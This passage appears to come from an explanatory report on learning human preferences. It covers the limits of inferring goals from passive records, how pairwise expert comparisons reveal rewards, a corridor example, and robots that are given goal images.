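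### Asking the expert and supplying the goal

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that passive recordings eventually stop helping to identify what a person wants. If two possible people would leave the same records but want different actions, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Reliable statements of preference, or experiments that change the person's situation, can tell them apart.

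Asking an expert to compare options can in principle reveal almost everything about their preferences. Skalse and colleagues consider an expert who compares short pieces of behaviour and makes random errors more often when the two are close in value. With unlimited answers and a known error rate, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. This includes the additive constant, because the expert can also compare a single step with doing nothing. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal less, since they give only the order of the options.

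In the corridor, the researcher would ask the expert whether moving from cell 1 to cell 2 is better than staying in cell 1, leaving aside what happens next. An expert who ignored the future would choose each answer half the time. But people may find the future hard to ignore and tend to prefer the move because of where it leads, so their answers would again reflect the value function. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say about their own values can also depend on details as trivial as the order of the questions.

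Users of the Keio robots supply the goal directly as an image, so the robots do not have to infer it from behaviour. An agent given a picture of cell 3 would have a reason to use the new door, even though no expert had ever done so. But if cell 3 were blocked, the picture would not show which of the other two cells the user would prefer, and a comparison of pixels might favour one of them for no good reason.
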